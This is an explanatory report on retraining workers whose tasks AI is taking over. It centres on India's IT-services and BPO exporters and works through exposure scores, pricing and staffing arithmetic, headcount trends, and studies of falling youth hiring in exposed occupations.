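# Retraining workers for AI, and the talent problem of countries that export technology services

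## What reskilling is, and how technology-services economies work

Reskilling means learning the skills for a different job, while upskilling means learning new skills for one's current job. The psychologist Margaret Beier drew a similar distinction at a US National Academies webinar, which Frueh (2025) reports in *Retraining Workers for the Age of AI*. Governments and employers have paid for both kinds of training for decades, mostly in response to factory closures, trade and earlier computers. Artificial intelligence has made retraining an issue for office workers too, because it can now do a good part of their work of writing, coding, checking and answering questions.

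India and the Philippines have an unusual amount at stake. Several million people there write software, run computer systems or handle customer support and paperwork for companies abroad. They receive and deliver nearly all of this work by computer, and the foreign clients decide whether to keep buying it.

### A job as a bundle of tasks

A task is a piece of work with its own result, such as running a test, resetting a password or calming an angry caller. A job is a bundle of tasks, and AI rarely affects all of them in the same way. It does some tasks entirely, speeds up others while a person stays responsible for them, and leaves the rest unchanged.

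*Roadmap for Job Creation in the AI Economy*, a report by the Indian government's policy think tank, NITI Aayog, breaks down two entry-level jobs in this way. The table follows that breakdown.

| Job | AI can do | AI speeds up | Gains importance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Junior software tester | Designing and running test cases, managing test data, re-testing after changes | Analysing requirements, reporting and tracking defects | Analysing unusual cases |
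| First-line IT support agent | Sorting tickets, installing software, opening and closing accounts, fixing connections and file access, basic hardware faults | Remote desktop support, work on operating systems | Empathy and patience with customers |

The middle column offers the junior tester little protection, because her seniors do most of that work. Two people in the same testing team can therefore have quite different prospects, depending on which tasks each of them does. The breakdown is the judgement of officials, industry executives and consultants from Boston Consulting Group, and some entries seem to overstate what AI can do. For example, a basic hardware fault sometimes needs a physical repair.

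Any such breakdown also goes out of date quickly, so a planner who relies on last year's list of safe tasks may train people for work that AI can now do. Drawing on data up to mid-2025, NITI Aayog put the productivity gain from AI at 10–20% across software development, up to 50–60% for simple applications, and under 10% for running networks and other infrastructure. By February 2026, NITI Aayog's *India's Technology Services* (2026) was urging firms to aim for 70% or more. On the *Q4 FY26 Earnings Conference Call* (2026) of Infosys, a large Indian software exporter, the chief executive described moving 3 million lines of a client's old COBOL code to a modern system 60% faster and 60% more cheaply than without AI.

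Whether a worker needs upskilling or reskilling depends on which of the job's tasks remain. A data architect, who designs how a company stores and moves its data, keeps the job but needs upskilling to prepare data for training AI models. In Frueh's account, Rachel Lipson of Harvard's Project on Workforce calls such occupations "retooled" jobs and thinks they may matter most for training policy, though much depends on what employers do. She distinguishes them from "frontier" jobs, which the technology creates and for which no proven course exists yet, and from "legacy" jobs such as tool and die making, which change little but still need new people as older workers retire. The first-line support agent is a harder case. NITI Aayog suggests that the agent could move up to second- or third-line support, where AI assists workers rather than replacing them. The agent would stay in the same building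 and perhaps on the same team, but the work is different enough for the move to count as reskilling, and there are fewer such posts than first-line agents.

### How to tell whether training worked

India's technology industry has trained more than 2 million people in AI, 200,000 to 300,000 of them in advanced skills, according to the trade association Nasscom's *India's tech industry continues to redefine AI-led transformation, efficiency and skilling* (2026). These figures don't measure whether anyone does better work, keeps a job or earns more as a result of the training.

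Comparing trainees' pay before and after a course does not show how much the course raised it, because people tend to sign up for training at a low point in their working lives. Suppose that 1,000 laid-off support agents apply for a course with 500 places. Many have no work, so the applicants' pay averages ₹10,000 a month. A year after the course, the trainees average ₹22,000. Their pay has more than doubled, but most of them would have found work anyway, so the course did not cause the whole increase.

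A randomised trial shows how much of the rise would have happened anyway. The organisers allot the 500 places by lottery and follow both winners and losers. With enough people, the lottery makes the two groups alike on average in everything, including motivation and family circumstances that no one recorded. If the losers average ₹20,000 a month one year later, the offer of a place was worth ₹2,000 a month, a sixth of the apparent gain. The trial measures the effect of the offer, so if only 400 of the 500 winners attend, the gain for each of them is nearer ₹2,500, provided that the offer did nothing for the other 100.

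Often there was no lottery, but researchers can make a matched comparison instead. They search tax or employment records for people of the same age, schooling, city and past pay who did not take the course. If these people average ₹18,000 a month, the estimated gain from the course is ₹4,000 a month, twice the true figure. The estimate is too high because the applicants were keener to find work than the people who never applied, and the records don't show keenness. The estimate can also be too low, since someone with a good job lead has less reason to enrol.

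A trial can overstate a course's benefit if trainees take jobs that people in the control group would otherwise have filled, because this lowers the control group's pay. The effect hardly matters with 500 trainees in a large city, but it could matter a great deal with 500,000 in one industry, and a small trial will not show it.

### How a services exporter earns its money

An exporter of technology services employs people in a lower-cost country and sells their work to clients in richer ones. Wipro, one of the largest Indian firms, lists the gap between Indian wages and American and European ones as a competitive advantage in its annual filing for FY26, the financial year that ended in March 2026. Wipro earns about 62% of its IT services revenue in the Americas and 27% in Europe. Most of the work happens far from the client. At Infosys, for example, the onsite share was 22.8% in the last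 quarter of FY26.

Under the oldest pricing model, time and materials, the client pays for the hours the supplier's staff work, so a tool that halves the hours also halves the bill. Wipro also signs fixed-price contracts, mixtures of the two, and contracts that pay per transaction, which need volume to be profitable. Under a fixed price, the supplier should keep the saving from higher productivity, but competition tends to take it away. Asked why higher productivity had not lifted margins, Infosys's finance chief, Jayesh Sanghrajka, said "the productivity will get passed back to the client largely". Some of Wipro's contracts allow a client to commission a comparison with rival suppliers' prices and efficiency, which can force a price cut for the rest of the term. NITI Aayog wants the industry to charge for results instead of effort, so that a firm that needs fewer people does not automatically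 earn less.

Projects use a staffing pyramid, with many junior staff under a few senior ones. A hypothetical team might have eight juniors, each costing the firm $15 an hour and billed at $25, and two seniors, each costing $45 and billed at $55. The client pays $310 an hour, and the firm keeps $100 after staff costs. If AI lets five juniors do the work of eight and the rates stay the same, the bill drops to $235 and the firm's share to $70. The client saves about a quarter, the firm loses 30% of its margin on the project, and three juniors need other work. The firm can recover only by finding more projects or charging more per hour. Cheap juniors matter so much to margins that Wipro lists failing to raise the proportion of less experienced employees as a risk to its profits.

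NITI Aayog describes three ways the staffing pyramid could change as AI spreads. It could keep its shape and shrink at every level. Its lower layers could gain most, leaving the people above them to manage code AI wrote. Or AI could take over most of the work at the bottom, and the remaining people would supervise it and need good judgement early in their careers. The third form would make training hardest, because juniors have traditionally acquired that judgement by doing the work AI would take over.

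To keep the base of the pyramid full, firms hire graduates in bulk every year and train them in-house. Infosys took on more than 20,000 in FY26, when it had over 328,000 employees, and planned a similar number for FY27. Training them lowers utilisation, the share of staff capacity spent on client work. Infosys's utilisation over FY26 was 84.4% without trainees and 81.1% with them, which implies that about one in 25 delivery staff was a trainee whom no client was paying for. Experienced staff also spend time between projects, known as being on the bench, and Wipro says its profitability depends partly on managing the bench well. Training people on the bench is cheap because they would otherwise be idle, whereas taking someone off a paying project to train also costs the firm that person's billings.

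Staff turnover makes it harder for a firm to justify paying for retraining. In FY26, 12.6% of Infosys's staff, or roughly 40,000 people, left voluntarily. The company attributed the fall in this rate from the year before partly to a soft market. The rate was 12.7% for the twelve months to September 2026, when the firm had 332,542 employees, according to EconoTimes' *Infosys Adds 4,480 Employees as IT Services Attrition Falls to 12.7%* (2026). If leavers were spread evenly, a third of any group that the firm trained would be gone within three years, many of them to competitors. Turnover also lets a firm shrink without dismissing anyone, by not replacing the people who leave. The loss then falls on graduates the firm never hired, who are not counted as displaced workers.

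### Outsourcing firms, BPO firms and capability centres

The employers that do this work have different reasons to retrain people. Outsourcing firms such as Infosys and Wipro build and maintain software and computer systems for many clients. Their need for a given skill depends on contracts that can end quickly; some of Wipro's let a client leave without cause on 15 days' notice. Business process outsourcing (BPO) firms, such as the customer-service specialist Teleperformance, handle customer support, accounts, payroll and similar work. Their staff do more routine tasks, and the firms have fewer technical jobs to move them into. Many large groups do both.

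A global capability centre is an office that a multinational owns and staffs, usually to serve its own operations. India had 2,117 of them in FY26, employing about 2.36 million people, according to Nasscom's *India's GCCs are increasingly leading the AI mandate for global enterprises* (2026). When AI saves labour in such a centre, the parent company keeps the saving and can in principle move the staff to other work within the company. That gives it a better reason to retrain them than an outsourcing firm has when a client cuts its order. The centres also compete with outsourcing firms for both work and staff, though the two are becoming harder to tell apart. Infosys, for example, recently signed a contract for a capability centre for an American regional bank.

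### The size of India's sector

Nasscom estimates the revenue of India's technology industry at $315 billion for FY26. IT services account for $149 billion of that, engineering and product development for $63 billion, business process outsourcing for $59 billion, software products for $23 billion and hardware for $21 billion. Exports bring in $246 billion, or 78% of the total, and NITI Aayog estimates that almost 60% of exports go to the United States. Nasscom's president put the workforce at 5.95 million, up from 5.82 million a year earlier, according to Outlook Business' *Indian Tech Industry Revenues to Grow 6.1% to $315 Bn in FY26*.

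Other counts differ widely from this one. *The Most Exposed Sector Meets the Shock* (2026), a preprint on Indian IT firms, puts the number of workers in IT services and BPO at roughly 5.4 million. The gap is too wide for one year's growth to explain. The lower figure may be older, and the trade association also revises its series. It raised its FY25 revenue figure from $282.6 billion to $297 billion, according to Outlook Business. NITI Aayog gives much higher numbers, with 7.5 to 8 million technology workers in 2023 and another 2 to 2.5 million in customer service. Both of its figures include workers outside the specialist firms, such as programmers at banks or retailers.

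The industry's total of 5.95 million workers seems to include those at the capability centres, since Nasscom (2025) described the centres as spanning services and BPO. If so, the centres employ about two in five of the industry's workers, and adding their staff to the total would count them twice.

About 6 million workers is the sensible base for retraining inside exporting firms, while a national programme open to anyone in a technology or support job would have to plan for closer to 10 million. Either way, the sector employs a small share of India's workers, though NITI Aayog estimates that it produces nearly 7% of GDP. NITI Aayog's figure of 13% for the sector's share of the total workforce cannot be right, because by the same document's count about 400 million Indians work in the informal sector alone, and a sector of 8 million workers would be only 2% of that.

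### The decisions in order

Someone planning to retrain these workers has to begin by finding out whose tasks AI is taking over, how soon, and what has already happened to hiring and headcount in the firms concerned. The next step is to identify the jobs they could move into, because a course can do little for people if no one is hiring for the job it prepares them for. The target job narrows the choice of programme, and the job and programme together largely determine how long the training takes. Much of the cost depends on that length, because trainees need money to live on, and someone has to go without their work, until the training ends.

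Who pays for retraining depends on the worker's situation. An employer may pay to retrain people it expects to keep, but someone already laid off has no employer to ask. New graduates are a separate case because they have no job to be retrained from, and so are scarce AI specialists, because a rival may hire them after a firm has trained them. Some workers will not find comparable work whatever course they take, and for them the question is how to limit their loss of income. A government that wants to do all this for millions of people has to organise it and check the results. It has to plan those checks before training places are given out, because only then can it assign places by lottery and later compare the people who got a place with those who did not.

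## Finding out which workers need retraining

A planner responsible for thousands of workers needs a way to rank their jobs before looking closely at any of them. The usual measure is AI exposure, the share of an occupation's tasks that AI could do or speed up. Exposure is fairly easy to measure, but either job losses or extra hiring can follow a high score. To judge which is more likely, the planner also needs to know about prices, customers and staff turnover.

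### How an exposure score is built

The calculation starts with a list of an occupation's tasks, which American researchers take from O*NET, a government database of what people in each occupation do. Each task then gets a rating. Many studies use the 2024 ratings by Tyna Eloundou of OpenAI and colleagues, who had people and the model GPT-4 judge whether a language model could at least halve the time a task takes without lowering its quality. In the version most of these studies use, a task gets 1 if the model could do this by itself, 0.5 if the model would need extra software built around it, and 0 otherwise. The occupation's score is the weighted average of these ratings.

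Tasks can be weighted by their importance or by the time they take. The table shows the calculation for a hypothetical customer-support agent, using working time as the weight.

| Task | Share of time | Rating | Share × rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering routine questions | 40% | 1 | 0.40 |
| Writing up calls | 15% | 1 | 0.15 |
| Correcting customers' accounts | 20% | 0.5 | 0.10 |
| Calming angry callers | 15% | 0 | 0 |
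| Coaching new colleagues | 10% | 0 | 0 |
| **Exposure score** | 100% | | **0.65** |

Older studies of computerisation ranked jobs by routine task intensity, the extent to which a job consists of rule-following tasks, and picked out clerks and assembly workers. Measures of exposure to generative AI also pick out people who write and analyse for a living. According to Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative*, economists at the Banque de France and the business school HEC Paris had a language model rate the tasks in the French employment service's directory of occupations. The ratings took account of the expertise a task needs, whether it requires physical presence, and how much it depends on human contact. Interpreters, translators, journalists and word-processing operators were among the most exposed.

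Clerical workers are still a large part of the group, and a planner who thinks first of programmers will miss many of them. Loupia (2026), in *Les femmes occupent 63 % des postes les plus exposés à l’IA*, puts the most exposed French employees at about 4.5 million, with accounting, administrative and secretarial staff at the top of the ranking. Nearly 63% of them are women, compared with 49.5% of all employees.

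Exposure scores become less reliable when researchers apply them to another country. India has no equivalent of O*NET, so *India's Jobs in Transition* (Ahmed, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) applies existing scores, including those of Eloundou and colleagues, to Indian occupations. This assumes that an accounts clerk in Chennai does the same tasks as one in Chicago. A clerk at an outsourcing firm may spend all day on one step of invoice processing, and her true exposure could be close to 0 or close to 1 whatever the score for her occupation. India's labour force survey also records only broad occupational groups, which put software testers together with developers.

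Published scores also go out of date. AI can now do work that a rater would have scored at 0 when GPT-4 came out in 2023. The scores are good enough for deciding which occupations to look at first, but within a firm it is better to ask supervisors how many hours each task takes and then test the tasks on current tools.

### Why a high score can mean fewer jobs or more

*Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment*, published by the French treasury (DG Trésor, 2026), describes two opposing effects. AI can replace workers whose tasks it automates, but it can also make workers more productive and so raise the demand for them. In *How Different Uses of AI Shape Labor Demand*, Aghion, Bunel and colleagues (2025) found that French firms increased both employment and sales after adopting AI. Employment grew even in occupations that other researchers had classed as replaceable by AI. It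 rose where firms used AI for computer security and fell where they used it for administrative processes. These firms adopted AI before ChatGPT, and because they chose to adopt it, some may have been about to grow anyway.

The difference between the two outcomes depends mostly on how much more customers buy when the price falls. Let *a* be the factor by which output per worker rises, so that *a* = 1.25 means each worker produces 25% more. A planner can estimate *a* from the task list. If routine questions take up 40% of the support agent's day and AI halves the time she spends on them, the same work takes 20% fewer hours, and *a* is 1 ÷ 0.8, or 1.25.

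Now suppose that the price falls in step with labour cost. Each unit of work takes 1/*a* as much labour as before, so the price also falls to 1/*a* of its old level. Let *e* be the elasticity of demand, which measures how strongly demand responds to price. If *e* is 0.5, a 1% price cut raises sales by about 0.5%. Sales therefore grow to *a*^*e* times their old level. Since each worker now produces *a* times as much, the firm needs *a*^*e* ÷ *a* as many workers:

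employment after ÷ employment before = *a*^(*e* − 1)

For a team of 1,000 with *a* = 1.25, the price falls by 20% and the results are as follows.

| Elasticity (*e*) | Change in sales | Workers needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 800 |
| 0.5 | +12% | 894 |
| 1 | +25% | 1,000 |
| 1.5 | +40% | 1,118 |

Employment grows only if *e* is above 1, and a larger productivity gain makes the growth or decline larger. If AI took over the routine questions and the call notes completely, *a* would be about 2.2, and the team would shrink to 671 with an elasticity of 0.5 or grow to 1,491 with an elasticity of 1.5. The exposure score is 0.65 in all these cases.

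Several of the formula's assumptions make it too optimistic for workers. It treats AI tools as free and labour as the only cost. It also assumes that customers get the whole saving, which many firms don't plan to pass on. Genre and Parpais describe a Banque de France survey of some 7,000 French firms in early 2026, in which firms did not expect their selling prices to fall significantly. If the price stays the same, customers buy no more than before, and the team falls to 800 whatever the elasticity. If only about half the saving reaches the price, the team falls to about 946 even with an elasticity of 1.5. The formula probably fits Indian outsourcing firms better, since Infosys expects to pass most of its productivity gains on to clients.

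The formula also leaves out clients who stop buying. A retailer whose own AI system answers its customers has no use for a cheaper support firm. The elasticity for one firm also differs from the elasticity for its industry. If only one firm cuts its price, it wins work from rivals, so its sales may rise a lot. Once every supplier has the same tools, they can't all take work from each other, and the industry grows only if clients want more of the service in total.

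Planners will seldom find a good estimate of the elasticity *e* for a service such as invoice processing, so they have to judge it themselves. A company needs the same number of payslips each month however little they cost, so *e* for payroll is near zero. Many companies have old software that they would replace if it were cheaper, so *e* for software work could well be above 1. It makes sense to run the formula over a range of values of *e* and to prepare retraining for any team that shrinks under most of those values.

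### Why hiring falls before anyone loses a job

If the team has to shrink from 1,000 people to 894 and 12% of staff quit each year, about the rate at Infosys, the firm can make the cut within a year without dismissing anyone. It hires 14 people instead of the 120 needed to replace everyone who quits, so headcount falls by 11% and hiring by 88%. If the firm spreads the cut over two years, it still hires only about half as many people as before each year.

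Young applicants feel the change first because most recruits to junior jobs are young. A fall in the share of departing workers whom a firm replaces is an earlier warning than layoffs, so a planner who waits for layoffs will act late.

Turnover can't always prevent layoffs. Fewer people quit when other employers aren't hiring, and if turnover drops to 8%, only 80 leave and the firm has to dismiss 26. The people who leave may also be the ones it wanted to keep. In the harsher case above, where the team has to shrink to 671, the firm would have to stop all hiring for just over three years to avoid layoffs. Few firms would wait that long, so layoffs become much more likely when AI takes over whole tasks quickly.

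### Evidence from rich countries

The most detailed American evidence comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), which uses records from the payroll company ADP. The records cover 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees a month, at firms the researchers could follow from January 2021 to June 2026. They sorted occupations into five equal groups by exposure to AI, using the ratings of Eloundou and colleagues, and compared employment with its level in November 2022, when ChatGPT was released.

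Overall employment rose by about 6% across the sample and by about 4% in the most exposed fifth. But among workers aged 22 to 25, it fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths and rose by about 10% in the other three. That leaves young people's employment in exposed jobs 19% below where it would be if it had kept pace with their employment in less exposed jobs (0.89 ÷ 1.10 is about 0.81). Older workers showed no comparable gap. Workshift, a newsletter on education and work, compared the 19% with a figure of 13% from a year earlier, but the 13% came from a different calculation that adjusted for conditions at each firm. Measured the same way, the gap grew from 15% to 19%.

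The gap came from hiring, as the turnover argument would predict. The rate at which young workers left or lost exposed jobs fell at least as much as it did in less exposed jobs. The 19% is not the share of jobs lost, because some young people who can't find an exposed job will take a less exposed one, which adds to the comparison group and widens the gap further.

Three findings support the idea that AI caused the gap, though Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't claim to have shown that it did. The gap kept growing long after US interest rates peaked, it remained when they left out technology firms, and the decline was concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to do tasks for them. Another possible explanation, especially important to India and the Philippines, is that American firms sent their junior work abroad. But young people also lost ground in exposed jobs that are hard to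 do remotely, such as bank teller and receptionist, so offshoring can't fully explain the gap.

The evidence is still open to serious doubt. Comparing occupations with similar shares of college graduates halves the estimated gap between the most and least exposed fifths, from 18 percentage points to 9. Graduates may have struggled for other reasons, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic, or because AI is good at what colleges teach, and the payroll data can't separate the two explanations. Exposed jobs also boomed during the pandemic and then fell back, although they are now well below where they started. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap was about 2 points in a national survey, too small to distinguish from zero, compared with 13 points in the payroll sample, which over-represents large firms and exposed occupations.

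French administrative records show a similar pattern. *Generative AI*, by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, combines records of hires and contract endings with a Banque de France survey of firms' AI use. Between November 2022 and March 2026, hires of 21- to 29-year-olds on permanent contracts fell by 28% in the most exposed occupations and by 7.5% in the least exposed, according to Le Monde Informatique. That amounts to about 75,000 fewer permanent hires a year in the exposed occupations. Over the same period, endings of permanent contracts fell by 23% in the most exposed occupations and by 6% in the least exposed.

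These falls are connected, because when fewer people leave, firms have fewer posts to refill. Hiring would have dropped somewhat even if no firm had cut any posts. Bergeaud and colleagues also found that firms using AI intensively did not differ significantly from others in total employment. This could mean that firms were adjusting gradually through hiring, but it could also mean that AI had so far had little effect and workers were holding on to their jobs in a weak market.

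Statistics Canada was more sceptical, finding no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring or pushed people out of work, according to CityNews' *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring* (2026). Its researchers used labour force surveys of people aged 15 to 64 from January 2006 to August 2026, and sorted jobs by their exposure to AI and by whether AI was more likely to assist workers or substitute for them. The hiring rate for people aged 15 to 29 fell from 4.0% to 3.3% in jobs with low exposure, but only from 3.2% to 3.0% in the jobs where AI was most likely to be a substitute. If AI were the main cause, the hiring rate should have fallen more in the second group.

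The hiring rate in coding-intensive jobs fell more steeply than that, from 2.5% to 1.9%. Tahsin Mehdi, who co-wrote the study, pointed out that the rate had been above 5% around 2020 and 2021 and that firms may have hired too many people then. He also mentioned American tariffs and swings in immigration, which make it hard to isolate the effect of AI in Canada. The Canadian study covers all workers under 30, whereas the American gap is widest between 22 and 25, so its average could hide a sharp fall among new graduates.

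Counts of layoffs that employers blame on AI can be too high or too low, though they seem like more direct evidence. DG Trésor notes that the first such layoffs were mainly in finance and IT, as exposure scores would suggest, and that firms sometimes use AI as a cover for other reasons. For example, a firm that overhired in 2021 may prefer to tell investors that it is modernising. The counts also miss jobs that firms cut by not replacing people who leave. They are therefore useful mainly for identifying firms and occupations to investigate.

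None of these studies relied on random or near-random differences in exposure to AI, so they can't show how much of the fall in youth hiring is due to AI. The American and French results still give planners a reason to start with junior jobs in exposed occupations.

### Who needs upskilling and who needs a new occupation

Training is the wrong remedy for some workers with high AI exposure scores. Rachel Lipson, in a paper that Workshift describes, asks policymakers to work out why young people aren't getting hired. They may lack skills, employers and applicants may be failing to find each other, there may be too few jobs, or beginners may cost more than they produce. The same questions apply to people who already have jobs. A tester whose firm has stopped hiring testers, while other firms nearby still want them, needs help with a job search more than a course.

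For the rest, the planner has to decide between upskilling and reskilling. The signs in the table help, and a supervisor or personnel department already knows most of them.

| What to look at | Suggests upskilling | Suggests a new occupation |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks left after AI | They fill most of the week | They fill a few hours, so fewer people can do them |
| How colleagues use AI | They direct and check it | They hand whole tasks to it |
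| Where the worker's skill comes from | Years of handling exceptions | Manuals, scripts and courses |
| Vacancies in the role | The firm replaces people who leave | The firm lets the posts lapse |
| Orders when the price falls | They grow faster than productivity | They barely grow |

The payroll study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues offers some support for the rows on AI use and skill. Among 22- to 25-year-olds, employment was about 10% lower for each standard deviation (a typical step up the range) that an occupation's AI use leaned further towards automation. For workers over 40, employment rose in occupations where people mostly worked alongside AI. Occupations that rely on knowledge from books and written procedures had slower growth in entry-level jobs, while those that rely on experience had faster growth among older workers. The pattern for book knowledge became statistically insignificant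 after the researchers adjusted for how many workers had degrees, so skill from experience is the better-supported sign.

When the signs conflict, vacancies and orders probably deserve the most weight, because they reflect what employers and customers are already doing. A worker's remaining tasks may look valuable, but if the firm needs only a third as many people to do them, most of the team will have to move to other work. Two agents with the same job title and the same exposure score of 0.65 can need very different retraining. One has spent eight years settling disputed insurance claims, and because her firm still recruits for that desk, she needs a few weeks with the new tools. The other has read delivery updates from a script for eight months, and his team has hired nobody since he joined. If the firm has no opening on the claims desk, he needs a different occupation and should start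 looking while he still has a salary.

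## What AI is doing to jobs in India, the Philippines and other services exporters

Firms that export technology services can keep only as many testers and support agents as their clients' contracts will pay for, and in 2026 the clients have had the stronger bargaining position.

### What clients now ask for

*AI reshapes India's IT services sector contracts* (Ishwarbharath, Abhirami and Suresh, Reuters, 2026) reports that clients want steep price cuts, shorter contracts and payment by result. The chief executive of Persistent Systems, a mid-sized Indian firm, told Reuters that clients were demanding the same work for 25–30% less. The Japanese bank Nomura estimates that clients now get AI-related savings of 25–40%, according to Webindia123's *AI-led price deflation to drag Indian IT revenue by 3-4% in FY27* (2026). Before AI, suppliers typically gave discounts of 15–25% when contracts were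 renewed. The cuts have been larger in application development, maintenance and infrastructure services than elsewhere.

*AI productivity pushes IT clients to reopen IT services contracts mid-cycle* (Dhruvaraj, 2026) describes clients that revisit their contracts before the renewal date because the work now needs fewer people and less time. Other clients take tasks back and do them in-house with AI.

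IT exporters are tying their fees to results in several ways. At Tata Consultancy Services (TCS), India's largest IT exporter, about 80% of contracts for finance, personnel and other business services now link the fee to measured outcomes. That share has doubled since late 2023, according to someone who spoke to Reuters anonymously. Cognizant agreed to split the savings from AI with Daimler Truck. The German utility E.ON pays HCLTech nothing for the first year of a cloud management contract, and later payments depend on efficiency gains and business results. The details of the Cognizant and HCLTech contracts also come from unnamed people, and the companies declined to discuss them or did not respond.

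### How revenue and headcount come apart

When a client pays for results instead of hours, the supplier can cut staff without charging less. How far revenue and headcount diverge depends on how much labour AI saves compared with how much the supplier has cut its price.

Suppose a client pays a supplier $10 million a year for the work of 400 people, or $25,000 per person. If the client renews the contract for 30% less, the supplier earns $7 million for the same work. To get back to $10 million at the new prices, it has to sell 43% more work.

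| Labour that AI saves | Staff still needed | Revenue per person | Staff once revenue is back at $10 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 340 | $20,600 | 486 |
| 30% | 280 | $25,000 | 400 |
| 45% | 220 | $31,800 | 314 |

In the middle row the client gets the whole saving, so revenue and headcount both fall by 30%. The supplier then needs 43% more work to keep its original 400 people. In the bottom row it recovers all its revenue but still has 86 fewer jobs. In the top row it has promised more than its tools can deliver and pays the difference itself. Mohit Joshi, the chief executive of Tech Mahindra, thinks some rivals are taking that risk by pricing in productivity gains of 70–80% over five to seven years. If that means each person produces 70–80% more, those rivals have promised to do the same work with 41–44% fewer people. Infosys told analysts that it had walked away from contracts that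 no longer made economic sense.

Large firms have also lost some of their advantage, because a supplier no longer needs a huge staff to win a large contract. In April to June 2026, revenue grew by 16% at Persistent and by a third at Coforge, both mid-sized firms, but by only 1–3% at TCS, Infosys, Wipro and HCLTech. Some of the work the large firms are losing has therefore moved to other Indian employers, and a worker who leaves TCS may find similar work at a smaller firm.

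Forecasters disagree about how long the price cuts will last. Nomura estimates that they will reduce the sector's revenue by 3–4% in FY27, and that the drag could start to ease within two to three quarters because much of the business has already had one round of cuts. The Indian brokerage Systematix expects more pressure in the near to medium term, even as demand for AI projects grows, according to Webindia123's *AI may deepen pricing pressure on Indian IT services* (2026). Nomura's argument holds only if one round of cuts is enough. But the tools keep improving, and shorter contracts let clients ask for another discount sooner, so Systematix's view seems safer to plan on.

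### Headcounts at India's five largest firms

TCS, Infosys, HCLTech, Wipro and Tech Mahindra together gained 12,718 employees in FY25 and lost about 7,000 in FY26, though counts of the loss differ. TCS alone lost 23,460 in FY26, falling from 607,979 employees to 584,519, according to The Star's *The end of ‘easy’ IT jobs?* The other four must have gained roughly 16,000 between them.

TCS laid off more than 12,000 people according to Ishwarbharath and colleagues, and nearly 20,000 according to Business Standard's *IT companies add 16,055 employees in H1FY27, but demand remains weak* (2026). Even by the higher count, several thousand more people left without being laid off, and TCS did not replace them.

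Between April and September 2026 the five firms added 16,055 people, compared with 3,097 in the same months of 2025. TCS grew for the third quarter in a row, and only Wipro shrank noticeably between July and September. There are several reasons to doubt that this growth is a recovery.

The TCS layoffs lowered the 2025 figure, which makes the increase look larger than it is. The gain of 16,055 is also small, at less than 2% of the five firms' staff, since TCS and Infosys alone employ more than 900,000 people.

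New graduates made up 60–65% of the net gain, according to the research firm UnearthInsight. Clients don't pay for trainees, so this part of the headcount reflects expected work more than current work. The finance chief of TCS told analysts that the company had invested in a larger bench of unassigned staff and was using more subcontractors to meet immediate needs. Those subcontractors don't appear in the headcount, even though they are working for clients.

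The total also hides job losses among experienced staff. Neeti Sharma, head of the recruitment firm TeamLease Digital, told Business Standard that layoffs exceeded replacement hiring among people with 5 to 12 years' experience in application maintenance, manual testing, infrastructure support, and first- and second-line support. Hiring for AI, cloud, cybersecurity and specialised engineering was growing by about 16% a year, while IT hiring overall had fallen by 3%. If she is right about second-line support, NITI Aayog's suggestion that first-line agents could move up into it looks less promising than it did in 2025.

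Sharma's account also gives reason to doubt the common view that AI mainly threatens beginners. V. Balakrishnan, a former finance chief of Infosys, told Reuters that "the pyramid model is gone". Yet TCS expects to recruit 25,000 graduates in FY27 and Infosys 20,000. Wipro expects to recruit at least the 7,500 it took the year before, although it had hired only 1,000 of them by October. Graduates cost less than experienced staff, and firms can train them on the new tools from the start. A tester with eight years' experience may know mainly the work that AI has taken over.

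Gaurav Vasu of UnearthInsight calls the relation between headcount and revenue "largely still linear", with revenue growing at 2–4%. That fits the middle row of the table, where clients get the whole saving. So far, revenue and jobs at the large firms have both grown slowly, with no strong sign of one growing without the other.

Outside the five, some employers cut jobs while others hired. TeamLease Digital counted close to 40,000 layoffs across India's technology industry in about a year to spring 2026, including many mid-level managers, and Oracle reportedly cut an estimated 10,000 jobs in India. Nasscom still counted a net gain of about 130,000 people across the industry in FY26, so other employers, including the capability centres, must have hired more people than these firms cut.

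### What firms told researchers about hiring

The broadest survey of how Indian employers have responded to generative AI is *AI and Jobs* (Mishra, Kedia and colleagues, 2026), from the Indian Council for Research on International Economic Relations (ICRIER), a think tank in Delhi. The researchers approached about 6,500 people working at IT firms in ten cities, and 651 responded. The respondents came from 620 firms, since some large companies had more than one participant. Interviews ran from November 2025 to January 2026, 72% of them in person.

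OpenAI supported the study, which began with discussions between the researchers and its staff. The company has an interest in the finding that its products don't destroy jobs. The low response rate may be a bigger problem, because firms that were cutting staff had a reason not to take part.

Of the respondents, 65% said that AI had reduced their hiring, 24% that it had increased it and 11% that it had made no major difference. A separate question asked how employment at each level had changed over the past 24 months, for whatever reason. At entry level, 55% reported a fall and 35% a rise. At mid-level, 25% reported a fall and 42% a rise. At senior level, 82% reported no change.

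These are percentages of firms, so a start-up with 50 people weighs as much as a company with 50,000, and about half the sample had 500 employees or fewer. The results for larger firms are therefore a better guide to the number of jobs. Among firms with revenue of ₹500 crore (₹5 billion) or more, 60% reported a fall in entry-level employment and 20% reported a rise.

Mishra and colleagues were surprised to find that demand had risen most for the occupations that respondents considered most exposed to AI. Respondents rated 14 occupations for exposure on a scale from 1 to 5. Statisticians and mathematicians scored highest, at 3.86, followed by application developers at 3.39. Lawyers and personnel staff scored lowest, at about 2.3. Demand was 0.32 higher on the researchers' scale for each extra point of exposure, and exposure accounted for about half the variation in demand between occupations.

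The demand scale biases this result upwards. An answer of "increased a lot" scored 1.5, "increased a little" 0.5 and "remained the same" 0, while the only option for a fall scored −1. If four firms in ten said that demand had risen a lot and the other six said that it had fallen, the occupation would score zero, so a positive score doesn't show that most firms wanted more of these workers. The bias affects every occupation, so it doesn't by itself create the pattern across occupations, but it could exaggerate the pattern if opinions about developers were more divided than opinions about lawyers.

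Other answers in the same survey were less positive. Respondents tended to report smaller teams in the divisions they said AI had affected most. Average scores by division ranged from −0.15 to −0.70 on a scale from −2 to +2, and software development was among the divisions that had shrunk least. In 38% of these cases, output had risen while the team had shrunk, and in 11% the reverse had happened. When asked in an open question which roles the industry was phasing out, respondents named data entry and clerical work in 32% of answers, manual testing in 15% and entry-level programming in 13%.

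Mishra and colleagues also mention that firms may be applying AI where demand is already growing fastest. In that case, demand for developers would have risen without AI, and a planner could learn little about AI's effect on jobs from the link between exposure and demand.

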